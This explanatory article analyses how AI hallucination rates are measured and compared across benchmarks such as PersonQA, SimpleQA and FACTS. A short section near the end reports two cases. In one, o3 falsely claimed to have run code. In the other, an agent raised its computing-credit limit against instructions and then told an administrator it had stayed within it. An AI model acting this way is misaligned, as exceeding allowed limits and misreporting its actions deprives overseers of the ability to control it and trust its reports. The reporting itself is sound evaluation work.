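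Both companies had a point about what the figures measured. Some questions were deliberately difficult, including some with false premises, so the rates don't estimate how often a typical lawyer gets a false answer. But a link to a real case doesn't help a lawyer much if the case doesn't support the claim. The results also describe the products as they were in 2024. A test that Vals AI published in October 2025 covered ChatGPT and three legal products but neither company's tools, so it doesn't show whether those tools have improved.

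A smaller test suggests that a product's design may have a large effect on its hallucination rate. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three products on questions about supplied documents. ChatGPT hallucinated in 6 of 15 responses, Gemini in 4 of 10, and NotebookLM, a Google product for working with documents, in 2 of 15. NotebookLM also runs on Gemini models, and the paper attributes its lower rate to how it retrieves and cites passages. With so few responses, though, the 95% intervals for ChatGPT (20% to 64%) and NotebookLM (4% to 38%) overlap widely.

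ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40% of their responses, but Gemini's faulty responses contained four hallucinations on average, compared with 1.5 for ChatGPT's. Across all responses, Gemini therefore averaged about 1.6 hallucinations per response and ChatGPT about 0.6.

### One name, several versions

An independent test result can go out of date without any change in the product's name. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress, so tests of "GPT-5 Instant" in September and November would have measured two different models. OpenAI reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations with people in distress by 65% to 80%. That figure doesn't measure hallucination, but it shows how much a model's behaviour can change under one name.

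In August 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chats used the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still used the July version. OpenAI's Astra launch page compares Astra with the version in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the API. The 12.2% hallucination rate it reports for "GPT-5.6 Sol" was therefore not measured on the version used in ordinary chats.

Changing versions also make it unsafe to combine reported improvements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol then reduced the rate by another 60%, the total reduction would be 81%. But that calculation is valid only if both comparisons used the same questions, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had updated in both May and June.

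### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations because the conversations are private. OpenAI has good reason not to publish them, but it could disclose more about the tests. For example, it didn't give the number of prompts alongside its GPT-5 production results, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Another team could repeat OpenAI's LongFact and FActScore tests as long as the models remained available, because the prompts are public and OpenAI published its grading instructions.

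Companies could also record corrections more clearly. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a dated change log, which notes that a misconfiguration affected some health results. By contrast, Forlini found the changes to Astra's hallucination rate by comparing archived copies of the launch page. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told her that scores often shift just before a launch, but companies should report what changed about a test when they revise a result.

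Public collections of chatbot conversations offer outsiders a partial substitute for private ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with one collection, WildChat, and found that the resulting forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were weaker but still informative. An independent tester could use the same conversations to compare several companies' models, with a grader that anyone could inspect. But developers could train on those conversations, and the results would not reflect the effects of each product's system prompt, search and memory unless the tester used the products themselves.

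## What the PersonQA figures for o3 and o4-mini show

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both hallucinated more than the older o1 on an internal test called PersonQA. The rates were 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1. According to the published figures, o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 but also more right ones, because it declined far fewer questions.

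### What OpenAI has disclosed about the test

In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) describes PersonQA as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people, intended to elicit hallucinations. OpenAI reports how often each model answered correctly (accuracy) and how often it hallucinated (hallucination rate).

The card doesn't give the number of questions, an example of one, the prompt, the grader or the models' reasoning effort. It also doesn't describe the people the questions are about, which matters because a test about heads of state would be much easier than one about minor poets. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote five days after the release that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. He found the doubling of the hallucination rate from o1 to o3 interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines.

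The version of the card that Willison quoted included only PersonQA results. OpenAI later added SimpleQA results, on which o1 and o3 were much closer than on PersonQA.

| | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

### What the percentages are shares of

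OpenAI's wording leaves the denominators of the accuracy and hallucination rates unclear. The card says PersonQA measures accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests that declined questions don't count. But if both rates were shares of attempted answers, and every answer was either right or wrong, they would add up to 100%. For o1, they add up to 63%.

The simplest explanation is that both figures are shares of all questions and that the models declined the rest. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for gpt-oss, its family of open models, supports this because it defines the hallucination rate by whether the model answered incorrectly. The same card reports 23.4% accuracy and a 75.0% hallucination rate for o4-mini on SimpleQA. These nearly match the 24% correct and 75% wrong that OpenAI published elsewhere, where it listed declined questions separately at 1%.

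If the PersonQA figures work the same way, the other measures follow from them.

| PersonQA, April 2025 | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong-answer share | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate among answers | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| AA hallucination rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |

The model o1 does best on every measure except accuracy, and o4-mini beats o3 only on the AA rate. o3 declined to answer about a fifth of the 41% of questions it didn't get right, while o4-mini declined a quarter of its 64%. o4-mini therefore looks slightly more careful on the AA rate, although more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Rounding in the published figures is too small to reverse this order.

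The figures for declined questions are less certain than the rest. If OpenAI's grader had a label for partly correct answers, the remainder would include those as well as declined questions. Accuracy may also be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of only those attempted, in which case o1 would have declined 44% of the questions, o3 12% and o4-mini 31%. Even then, o3 would have answered many more questions than o1 and been wrong about twice as often when it answered.

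### From o1 to o3

For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The published totals don't show how the two models' answers differed on individual questions. o3 may have tried 29 questions that o1 had declined and got 17 of them wrong, but very different patterns are also possible. The table gives two invented cases that both produce exactly the totals OpenAI reported.

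| What o1 did on 100 questions | o3 in the first case | o3 in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 47 right | 47 right | 35 right, 12 wrong |
| 16 wrong | 16 wrong | 8 right, 8 wrong |
| 37 declined | 12 right, 17 wrong, 8 declined | 16 right, 13 wrong, 8 declined |

In the first case, o3 is as reliable as o1 on every question that o1 answered, and all the additional errors are on questions that o1 did not answer. A user who already checks doubtful answers would have little reason to worry. In the second case, o3 gives wrong answers to a quarter of the questions that o1 got right, so the user loses some correct answers and gains others. OpenAI could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing the nine totals in such a table, without revealing any questions.

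### Whether o3 knows less or guesses more

o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, so the results don't suggest that it knows less about people. They are also weak evidence that it knows more, because o1 declined 37% of the questions and may have known some of the answers. o1 would have matched o3's accuracy if it had answered those questions and got about a third of them right.

SimpleQA gives a closer comparison of what o1 and o3 know, because o1 declined only about 9% of the questions and o3 declined almost none. Accuracy was 47% for o1 and 49% for o3. To match o3, o1 would have needed to get about two of every nine questions it declined right.

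OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. This fits the PersonQA totals well. It also helps explain why the effect was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 already answered 91% of the questions, so o3 could add at most nine answers per 100. It answered every question, giving two more correct answers and seven more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1.

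The explanation describes what o3 did but not why, and OpenAI acknowledges that more research is needed to understand the cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones can make a model answer more often, but the card doesn't give enough detail about o3's training to test whether that happened here.

Answering more questions can also raise a model's error rate among the answers it gives, without any loss of ability. Suppose a student answers 63 exam questions and gets 16 wrong, then guesses at another 29 and gets 17 of those wrong. The student's error rate rises from 25% to 36%, the same rise as from o1 to o3, even though none of the original answers has changed.

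The value of o3's additional answers depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, o3 scores higher than o1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 12/17 of a point, or about 0.71, and o1 scores higher when the penalty is larger. Someone trying to remember an actor's name for a quiz might prefer o3, while someone writing an obituary without access to other sources would be better off with o1.

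### Whether o4-mini is worse because it is small

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 and o3 because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The results fit the claim about knowledge, since o4-mini answered more of the PersonQA questions than o1 (84% compared with 63%) but got fewer right.

Results for other models show why the second half needs a qualification. The table combines figures from three more OpenAI system cards: the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) for January 2025, the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) for February, and the gpt-oss card for August. The last two columns are again based on the assumption that both published figures are shares of all questions.

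| PersonQA | Date | Correct | Wrong-answer share | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | January | 20% | 27% | 53% | 58% |
| o3-mini | January | 22% | 15% | 64% | 41% |
| o1 | February | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o4-mini | August | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 30% | 49% | 21% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August | 16% | 53% | 31% | 77% |

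The small model o3-mini got only 22% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate of 15% was lower than o1's in either month because it declined almost two thirds of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 41% of the time, more often than o1. A lack of knowledge therefore makes a model's answers less reliable, but the model can still decline to answer. The main difference between o4-mini and o3-mini is that o4-mini answered more than twice as many questions in April. A net 14 of every 47 additional answers were right.

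A model that is cautious on one test may not be cautious on another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* gives SimpleQA results of 15% accuracy and 80.3% hallucination that almost certainly belong to o3-mini. Steel's *General reasoning benchmark* lists a similar accuracy for o3-mini, 13.4%. If the results are o3-mini's, it declined 64% of the questions on PersonQA but only about 5% on SimpleQA. The difference might come from the prompts, or o3-mini may have been more reluctant to make claims about people than about other subjects.

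Browsing results also help test the effect of model size. On FActScore biographies without browsing, o4-mini apparently had the highest claim-level hallucination rate that OpenAI reported, 37.7%, compared with 24.2% for o3. With browsing, o4-mini's reported rate appears to be 5.1%, slightly below o3's. The smaller model's disadvantage disappeared when it could search, which would be expected if missing knowledge was the cause.

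### Whether reasoning training causes hallucination

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train all its o-series models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Since o3 was newer than o1 and hallucinated more, some readers concluded that reasoning training itself increased hallucination.

PersonQA is poor evidence that reasoning training increases hallucination. Both models in the comparison are reasoning models, so the presence of reasoning training can't explain the difference between them. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, has the lowest hallucination rate in any of these cards. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI contrasts with its reasoning models, had a rate of 19%, which is higher than the rate reported for o1 in April but lower than the one reported in February. A narrower claim, that more of this training or a particular form of it caused o3's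 errors, could still be true.

GPT-4o, an ordinary non-reasoning chat model, would be a useful comparison, but OpenAI's labels for its results conflict. The February card lists GPT-4o with an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52%. The January card lists the same results, to one more decimal place, under the heading "GPT 4o-mini", although the text above the table names GPT-4o. Both o3 and o4-mini have higher accuracy and lower hallucination rates than these figures, but this shows that they beat GPT-4o only if the February label is correct.

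The evidence from biographies points the other way. Without browsing, GPT-4o's claim-level hallucination rate on FActScore was apparently 5.6%, less than a quarter of o3's. Reasoning training may have made o3 more likely to state details it could not recall. But the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and GPT-4o may have included only facts that were easier to get right.

Later reasoning models also did better. OpenAI's GPT-5 card names gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and the newer model made far fewer errors on the same biographies. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than its predecessor, o4-mini, so a reasoning model can evidently learn to decline.

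A fair test of the effect of reasoning training would compare copies of one model saved before and after the training, using the same PersonQA questions and prompt. OpenAI presumably has such copies, but none of these cards includes that comparison.

### Whether chance explains the gap

OpenAI does not report margins of error or the number of questions for PersonQA, but readers can estimate how small the test would have to be for chance to plausibly explain the results.

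Suppose it had only 100 independent questions, of which o1 hallucinated on 16 and o3 on 33. Treating the results as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.16 × 0.84/100 + 0.33 × 0.67/100) = 0.060,

or 6 percentage points. The gap of 17 points is almost three times as large, and chance alone would produce one that big less than 1% of the time. By the same formula, about 48 questions would be enough for the gap to pass the usual 5% threshold.

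The models presumably answered the same questions, which normally makes a comparison more precise. The evidence for a difference is weakest if the two models never hallucinate on the same question, so that o3 alone fails on 33 questions and o1 alone fails on 16. Even then, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally likely to hallucinate.

PersonQA probably has more than 100 questions, because OpenAI has reported rates to a tenth of a percentage point, such as 14.8%, which a single run on exactly 100 questions can't produce. The main doubt is whether the test asks several related questions about each person, which would widen the margin of error. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test is very small or its questions are closely related.

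Even if the margin of error were small, the gap between o1 and o3 might not apply to other kinds of questions. A test with 10,000 questions about minor poets could measure the gap precisely and still reveal little about how the models answer questions about chemistry. OpenAI noted in the earlier system cards that it needed to do more work on subjects such as chemistry, which its hallucination tests didn't cover.

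### How the results changed between cards

In February 2025, o1 answered 55% of PersonQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 20%. In April, the figures were 47% and 16%. OpenAI says in the April card that it tests the latest versions of live models, so results may vary slightly from those published at launch. An eight-point fall in accuracy is more than slight. Chance could explain it on a test of 100 questions, but not on a test of 1,000.

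The February results change what o3 seems to have gained.

| | April o1 to o3 | February o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional answers per 100 questions | 29 | 17 |
| Additional right answers | 12 | 4 |
| Additional wrong answers | 17 | 13 |

Compared with o1's February results, o3 gave about three more wrong answers for every additional right one. The April comparison is probably fairer because OpenAI is more likely to have used the same procedure for models in the same table. But a customer who had been using o1 in February would have seen a smaller benefit from switching to o3 than the April table suggests.

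The newer o1 looks much less prone to hallucination by its AA rate, which fell from 44% to 30% because it declined more questions. The error rate among its answers barely changed, from 27% to 25%.

The change was larger for o4-mini. Its hallucination rate fell from 48% in April to 36.1% in August, while its accuracy stayed at about 36%. Nearly all the difference therefore came from questions that it answered wrongly in April and declined to answer in August. The August card doesn't explain the drop, which could have come from a new version of the model or a change to the prompt or the grader. The 12-point drop is more than two thirds of the gap between o1 and o3 in April.

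Combining figures from different cards can therefore mislead. The August card gives gpt-oss-120b a PersonQA hallucination rate of 49.1%, which looks almost equal to o4-mini's April rate of 48%. But the August table gives o4-mini a rate of 36.1%, 13 percentage points lower than gpt-oss-120b's. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had a rate of 53.2%. OpenAI expected both gpt-oss models to do worse than o4-mini because of their size.

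OpenAI also publishes results outside its system cards. In May 2025 it launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, which it planned to update periodically, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. A summary by xinli95, in *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists PersonQA and SimpleQA as the hub's hallucination tests, so the hub is the natural place to look for later models' scores. To compare those scores with the April 2025 ones, a reader would need to know whether the questions, prompt or grader had changed.

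### OpenAI's tests on Claude models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI's report, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025), includes two hallucination tests of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and four OpenAI models. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025), focuses on other behaviour, such as flattering users and helping with misuse.

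OpenAI's Person Hallucinations Test (v4) resembles PersonQA, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the two are related. The test draws its prompts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Some prompts ask for details such as a person's date of birth, citizenship or doctoral adviser, and others ask for a whole biography. A single wrong detail makes the response count as a hallucination, so the result is the share of responses with at least one wrong detail.

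The Claude models had very low hallucination rates on PersonQA because they often declined to answer, on as many as 70% of the questions across the two tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often on PersonQA, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models but also hallucinated more. For example, when OpenAI asked for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information, while o3 wrote one that OpenAI counted as correct.

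On SimpleQA without browsing, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so their error rates among answered questions were also similar, even though the Claude models got a much smaller share of all the questions wrong. Declining more often didn't always make the remaining answers reliable. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the questions about music and entertainment, but only a quarter of the answers it gave were correct.

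GPT-4o did best on the person test, ahead of o3 and o4-mini. If the 52% in the February card is GPT-4o's PersonQA rate, this reverses the earlier order. The mislabeled column, a new version of GPT-4o or the different questions might explain the reversal. Two tests that ask about people can evidently rank models differently on how much they hallucinate.

Some of OpenAI's examples also show how much the results depend on the grader. One prompt asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and publisher. o3 replied that they had no effect because he died in 1990, but it treated the allegations as real. OpenAI gives this reply as an example of a hallucination. GPT-4o corrected the false premise. On SimpleQA, when asked about the second video ever uploaded to YouTube, Opus 4 explained that it was difficult to identify, and the grader marked this correct. Sonnet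 4 replied that it had no reliable information, which counted as declining.

OpenAI suggests that its models may do badly on SimpleQA without browsing because it trained them assuming they could browse. If the same applies to PersonQA, o3's 33% hallucination rate may be partly due to testing it without a tool it was trained to rely on. Many ChatGPT users had that tool, so the rate would overstate how often they received false answers to similar questions. OpenAI also cautions that these tests aren't exact comparisons, because it built them to be difficult and ran them on Anthropic's models with little adjustment.

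### Claims about actions that o3 had not taken

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported a different kind of falsehood in o3. It tested a pre-release version and found that the model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. When challenged, the model sometimes defended the claim with more invented details, such as having run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

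The April system card describes a related case from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. An AI agent had a limit of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change it. The agent raised the limit to 500, then falsely told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

PersonQA can't detect either behaviour. It checks answers against public facts about people, whereas checking a claim to have run some code requires a record of what the model did. A model could do well on PersonQA and still invent its own actions, or the reverse. Transluce's findings are a separate reason for caution about o3, but they don't explain its 33% rate or independently confirm it.

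## The same models across different tests

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 15 models on a test of answering from a supplied document but 13th on a test of answering with web search. OpenAI's o3 came 14th with documents and fourth with search. Both tests belong to the FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind launched with the data-science site Kaggle in December 2025.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of each model's responses were accurate on the suite's four tests. The table gives these results for eight models, with figures from other tests in the last column. The HalluHard figures date from February 2026, and all the others date from 2025.

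| | Memory | Search | Documents | Images | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 69% | 46% | SimpleQA Verified: 72% correct. Vectara's new set: 13.6% hallucinated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% | 74% | 47% | SimpleQA Verified: 55% correct |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 70% | 44% | SimpleQA Verified: 51% correct. Vectara's new set: over 10% hallucinated |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 75% | 55% | 26% | AA hallucination rate: 64%. Vectara's new set: over 10% hallucinated |
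| o3 | 57% | 75% | 36% | 40% | PersonQA: 33% hallucinated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 73% | 62% | 39% | HalluHard: 60% hallucinated, or 30% with search |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 75% | 62% | 31% | Vectara's new set: over 10% hallucinated |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33% | 65% | 55% | 33% | AA hallucination rate: 48% |

The models that led AA-Omniscience in November 2026, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, came out too late for these results.

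### The four FACTS tests

The memory test has 2,104 closed-book questions on subjects that many people had shown interest in, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. Google kept only questions that five downloadable models had all failed. None of those five is among the 15 ranked models, so the filter didn't directly lower any ranked model's score.

The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine, Brave. Most questions take several steps. One gives a drug's database number and asks when European regulators granted the drug a particular status, so the model has to identify the drug first. Google removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and that model then came last of the 15. The filter may have contributed to that result and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rank, but Gemini 3 Pro still came first.

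In the document test, a model answers a request using only a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the grader first checks whether the response addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports the response. A response can therefore fail without containing a hallucination. For example, a model that copied irrelevant sentences from the document would fail, although it could do well on a test that checked only for unsupported statements.

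The image test has about 1,500 questions. People listed the essential facts for each question, and a response must cover them without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. One model described a mural of the letters A to I and covered all four essential facts. It failed because it described the artist's signature as white and inside the mural, when the signature was black and below the mural.

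The overall FACTS score is the average of the four accuracies, so models with similar scores can differ on the individual tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 and GPT-5 scored 61.8, but GPT-5 was 14 points better with search and 7 points worse from memory.

A newer model can also improve on one test and get worse on another. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test. But its failure rate on the document test was 31%, up from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates have a margin of error of about two points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

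Subtracting these accuracies from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because models can decline to answer. GPT-5 mini came 14th of the 15 models on the memory test, with 16% correct, but it declined 68% of the questions and got only about 16% wrong, the lowest share of any model. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy, got about 22% wrong.

The image results have a similar problem. GPT-5 contradicted the facts in 35% of its responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 43%, but Gemini scored slightly higher on accuracy because it covered the essential facts more often.

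### Why Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ

The next table uses Cheng and colleagues' detailed results to separate how often these two models answered correctly from how often they declined to answer. The last two rows are calculated from the others. Claude's accuracy with search is 70% in the detailed results but 75% in the summary, perhaps because of a different reasoning setting.

| | Gemini, memory | Claude, memory | Gemini, search | Claude, search |
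|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 29% | 84% | 70% |
| Declined | 1% | 31% | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong-answer share | 22% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Error rate among answers | 22% | 58% | 12% | 10% |

Claude declined to answer some questions, but that cannot explain the whole gap with Gemini on the memory test. Even if Claude had answered all of those questions correctly, it would have got only 60% right, 16 points fewer than Gemini, so it evidently recalled fewer of the facts.

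With search, Claude got a smaller share of all the questions wrong than Gemini did, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Among the questions each model answered, Claude's error rate was also lower, but only by about two points, and that difference is less certain. Search can supply a fact that a model doesn't remember, but Claude still declined more than a fifth of the questions. The two tests use different questions, so the fall in Claude's error rate from 58% to 10% doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

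How often Claude declines to answer also depends on the test. When Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified without an instruction to guess, Sonnet 4.5 declined about twice as large a share of the questions as on the FACTS memory test.

Gemini's advantage in knowledge helped much less when the model had to stay within a text. Gemini beat Claude by 7 points on the FACTS document test, compared with 47 on the memory test. On Vectara's new articles, both models did worse than the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

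Fan and colleagues argue in *HalluHard* that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact to a summary has ignored the instruction to use only the article, but it hasn't shown a gap in its knowledge. A well-informed model may even be more likely to do this, because it has more to add.

Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the FACTS document requests but only 13.6% of Vectara's articles. Answer length may explain the difference. FACTS requests call for long answers that the document must fully support, while Vectara limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length. Responses that don't address the request also fail on FACTS.

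The choice of grader is unlikely to explain the gap on the memory test. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every answer three times and could be biased towards some models, but the models ranked in the same order when Cheng and colleagues tried a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. Graders also compare short answers with a reference, which leaves little room for bias to produce a 47-point gap.

The image test leaves more room for grading errors. In a check of the automatic grader, human annotators found only 63% of the contradictions it flagged. Small differences between models on that test may therefore come from the grader.

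### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation shows how similarly two tests order the same models. To calculate Spearman's version, rank the n models on each test and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, −1 means that they are reversed, and values near 0 mean that one order gives little information about the other.

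Five models have published accuracies on both SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS memory test that can serve as an example.

| | SimpleQA Verified | Rank | FACTS memory | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 1 | 76% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 2 | 63% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 3 | 56% | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 4 | 16% | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 5 | 20% | 4 | 1 |

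The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five models can finish in 120 orders, and only five of those give a correlation this high, so one would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Both are closed-book tests of short facts, so we would also expect them to agree closely.

The four FACTS tests agree much less with each other. These correlations use the accuracies of all 15 models.

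| | Search | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Search | | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Documents | | | 0.54 |

Models' rankings with search therefore tell us almost nothing about their rankings with documents or images, though the uncertainty is large. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation ρ across n models is tanh(artanh ρ ± 1.96/√(n − 3)). For memory and documents, the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent models and many of these 15 come from the same families.

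The result also depends on how the models are ranked. Ranking them by error rate among answers instead of accuracy gives a correlation of −0.03 between the memory and search tests. Ranking them by the share of questions they declined gives 0.79, with an interval of about 0.47 to 0.93. Models that declined more questions on one test tended to decline more on the other, but those with lower error rates on one were not especially likely to have lower error rates on the other.

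### Agreement between different organisations' tests

Two closed-book tests can still disagree if they ask about different subjects. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. On the FACTS memory test, the order was reversed. Net scores calculated from the FACTS results give the same reversed order (25 for Grok 4, −2 for GPT-5.1 and −4 for Claude), so the scoring formula doesn't explain the disagreement.

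| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, FACTS memory | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, AA-Omniscience | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Grok 4, FACTS memory | 59% | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4, AA-Omniscience | 39% | 39% | 22% |

The AA-Omniscience rows exclude partly correct answers. Claude's results were similar on both tests, while Grok's accuracy was 20 points lower on AA-Omniscience. The FACTS questions include musicians and boxers, while AA-Omniscience concentrates on professional subjects such as law and software. Grok may be better at the FACTS subjects. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which encourages models to admit ignorance, may also have led Grok to decline more often. With only three models, the ranking would completely reverse by chance one time in six.

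Published comparisons of rankings often count reversed pairs. Kendall's rank correlation takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they reverse, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison with human annotators, FaithJudge reversed 6 of 45 pairs and the original Vectara leaderboard reversed 16. If there were no ties, the correlations are 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the leaderboard.

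FaithJudge and Vectara's original leaderboard can also be compared directly. The *Poster* figures below come from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), and the leaderboard figures from Vectara's August 2025 edition.

| | Original leaderboard | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

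Spearman's correlation between the two leaderboards is −0.2 for these four models. It rises to 1 without DeepSeek-R1-0528, which moves from last to first, because the other three models are in the same order on both. A rank correlation based on so few models can depend entirely on one of them. The two leaderboards also use different tasks.

### Choosing a test for a particular use

A buyer should start with where the model will get its facts, because that was the main difference between the tests that disagreed.

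| Use | Most relevant tests | Figure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| General questions without search | SimpleQA Verified, FACTS memory | Error rate among answers, with the share declined |
| Professional questions without search | AA-Omniscience | Results for the relevant field |
| Short questions with search | FACTS search | Wrong-answer share and share declined |
| Summaries of supplied documents | Vectara's new set, FACTS documents | Rates on documents of similar length and difficulty |
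| Long answers with sources | HalluHard with search | Share of claims that the cited source doesn't support |
| Questions about pictures or charts | FACTS images | Share of responses with a contradiction |

SimpleQA is no longer much use for comparing models that can search. According to *HalluHard*, GPT-5's thinking model got 95.1% right with search, which is close to the limit set by errors in the reference answers.

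Tests of factual knowledge also miss faulty links, such as the web addresses Grok 3 invented. These errors matter more than a trivia score to a reader who needs to check sources.

Some tests are designed for specific jobs. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes DeepSearchQA, whose 900 prompts require complete lists of answers, so it suits someone who needs to find every item that meets certain conditions. Artificial Analysis tests legal work on 120 private tasks from the company Harvey. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The resulting score is closer to what a law firm needs than a hallucination rate on short legal questions, but it combines hallucination with the general quality of the work.

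For programmers, the coding questions in *HalluHard* are the most relevant. They would expose an error such as importing "dataframe" from NumPy, a Python library that has no such component. A model's hallucination rate on court cases or medical guidelines is a poor substitute for its coding rate, because *HalluHard* counts individual claims in those areas but whole responses in programming.

Someone with more than one use for a model can average only the relevant tests. For example, a person who needs an assistant to search the web and answer questions about documents, but not to answer questions about pictures or from memory, can average just the search and document results in Cheng and colleagues' summary. Gemini 3 Pro stays in first place on that average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from tenth to fourth and o3 falls from fifth to twelfth.
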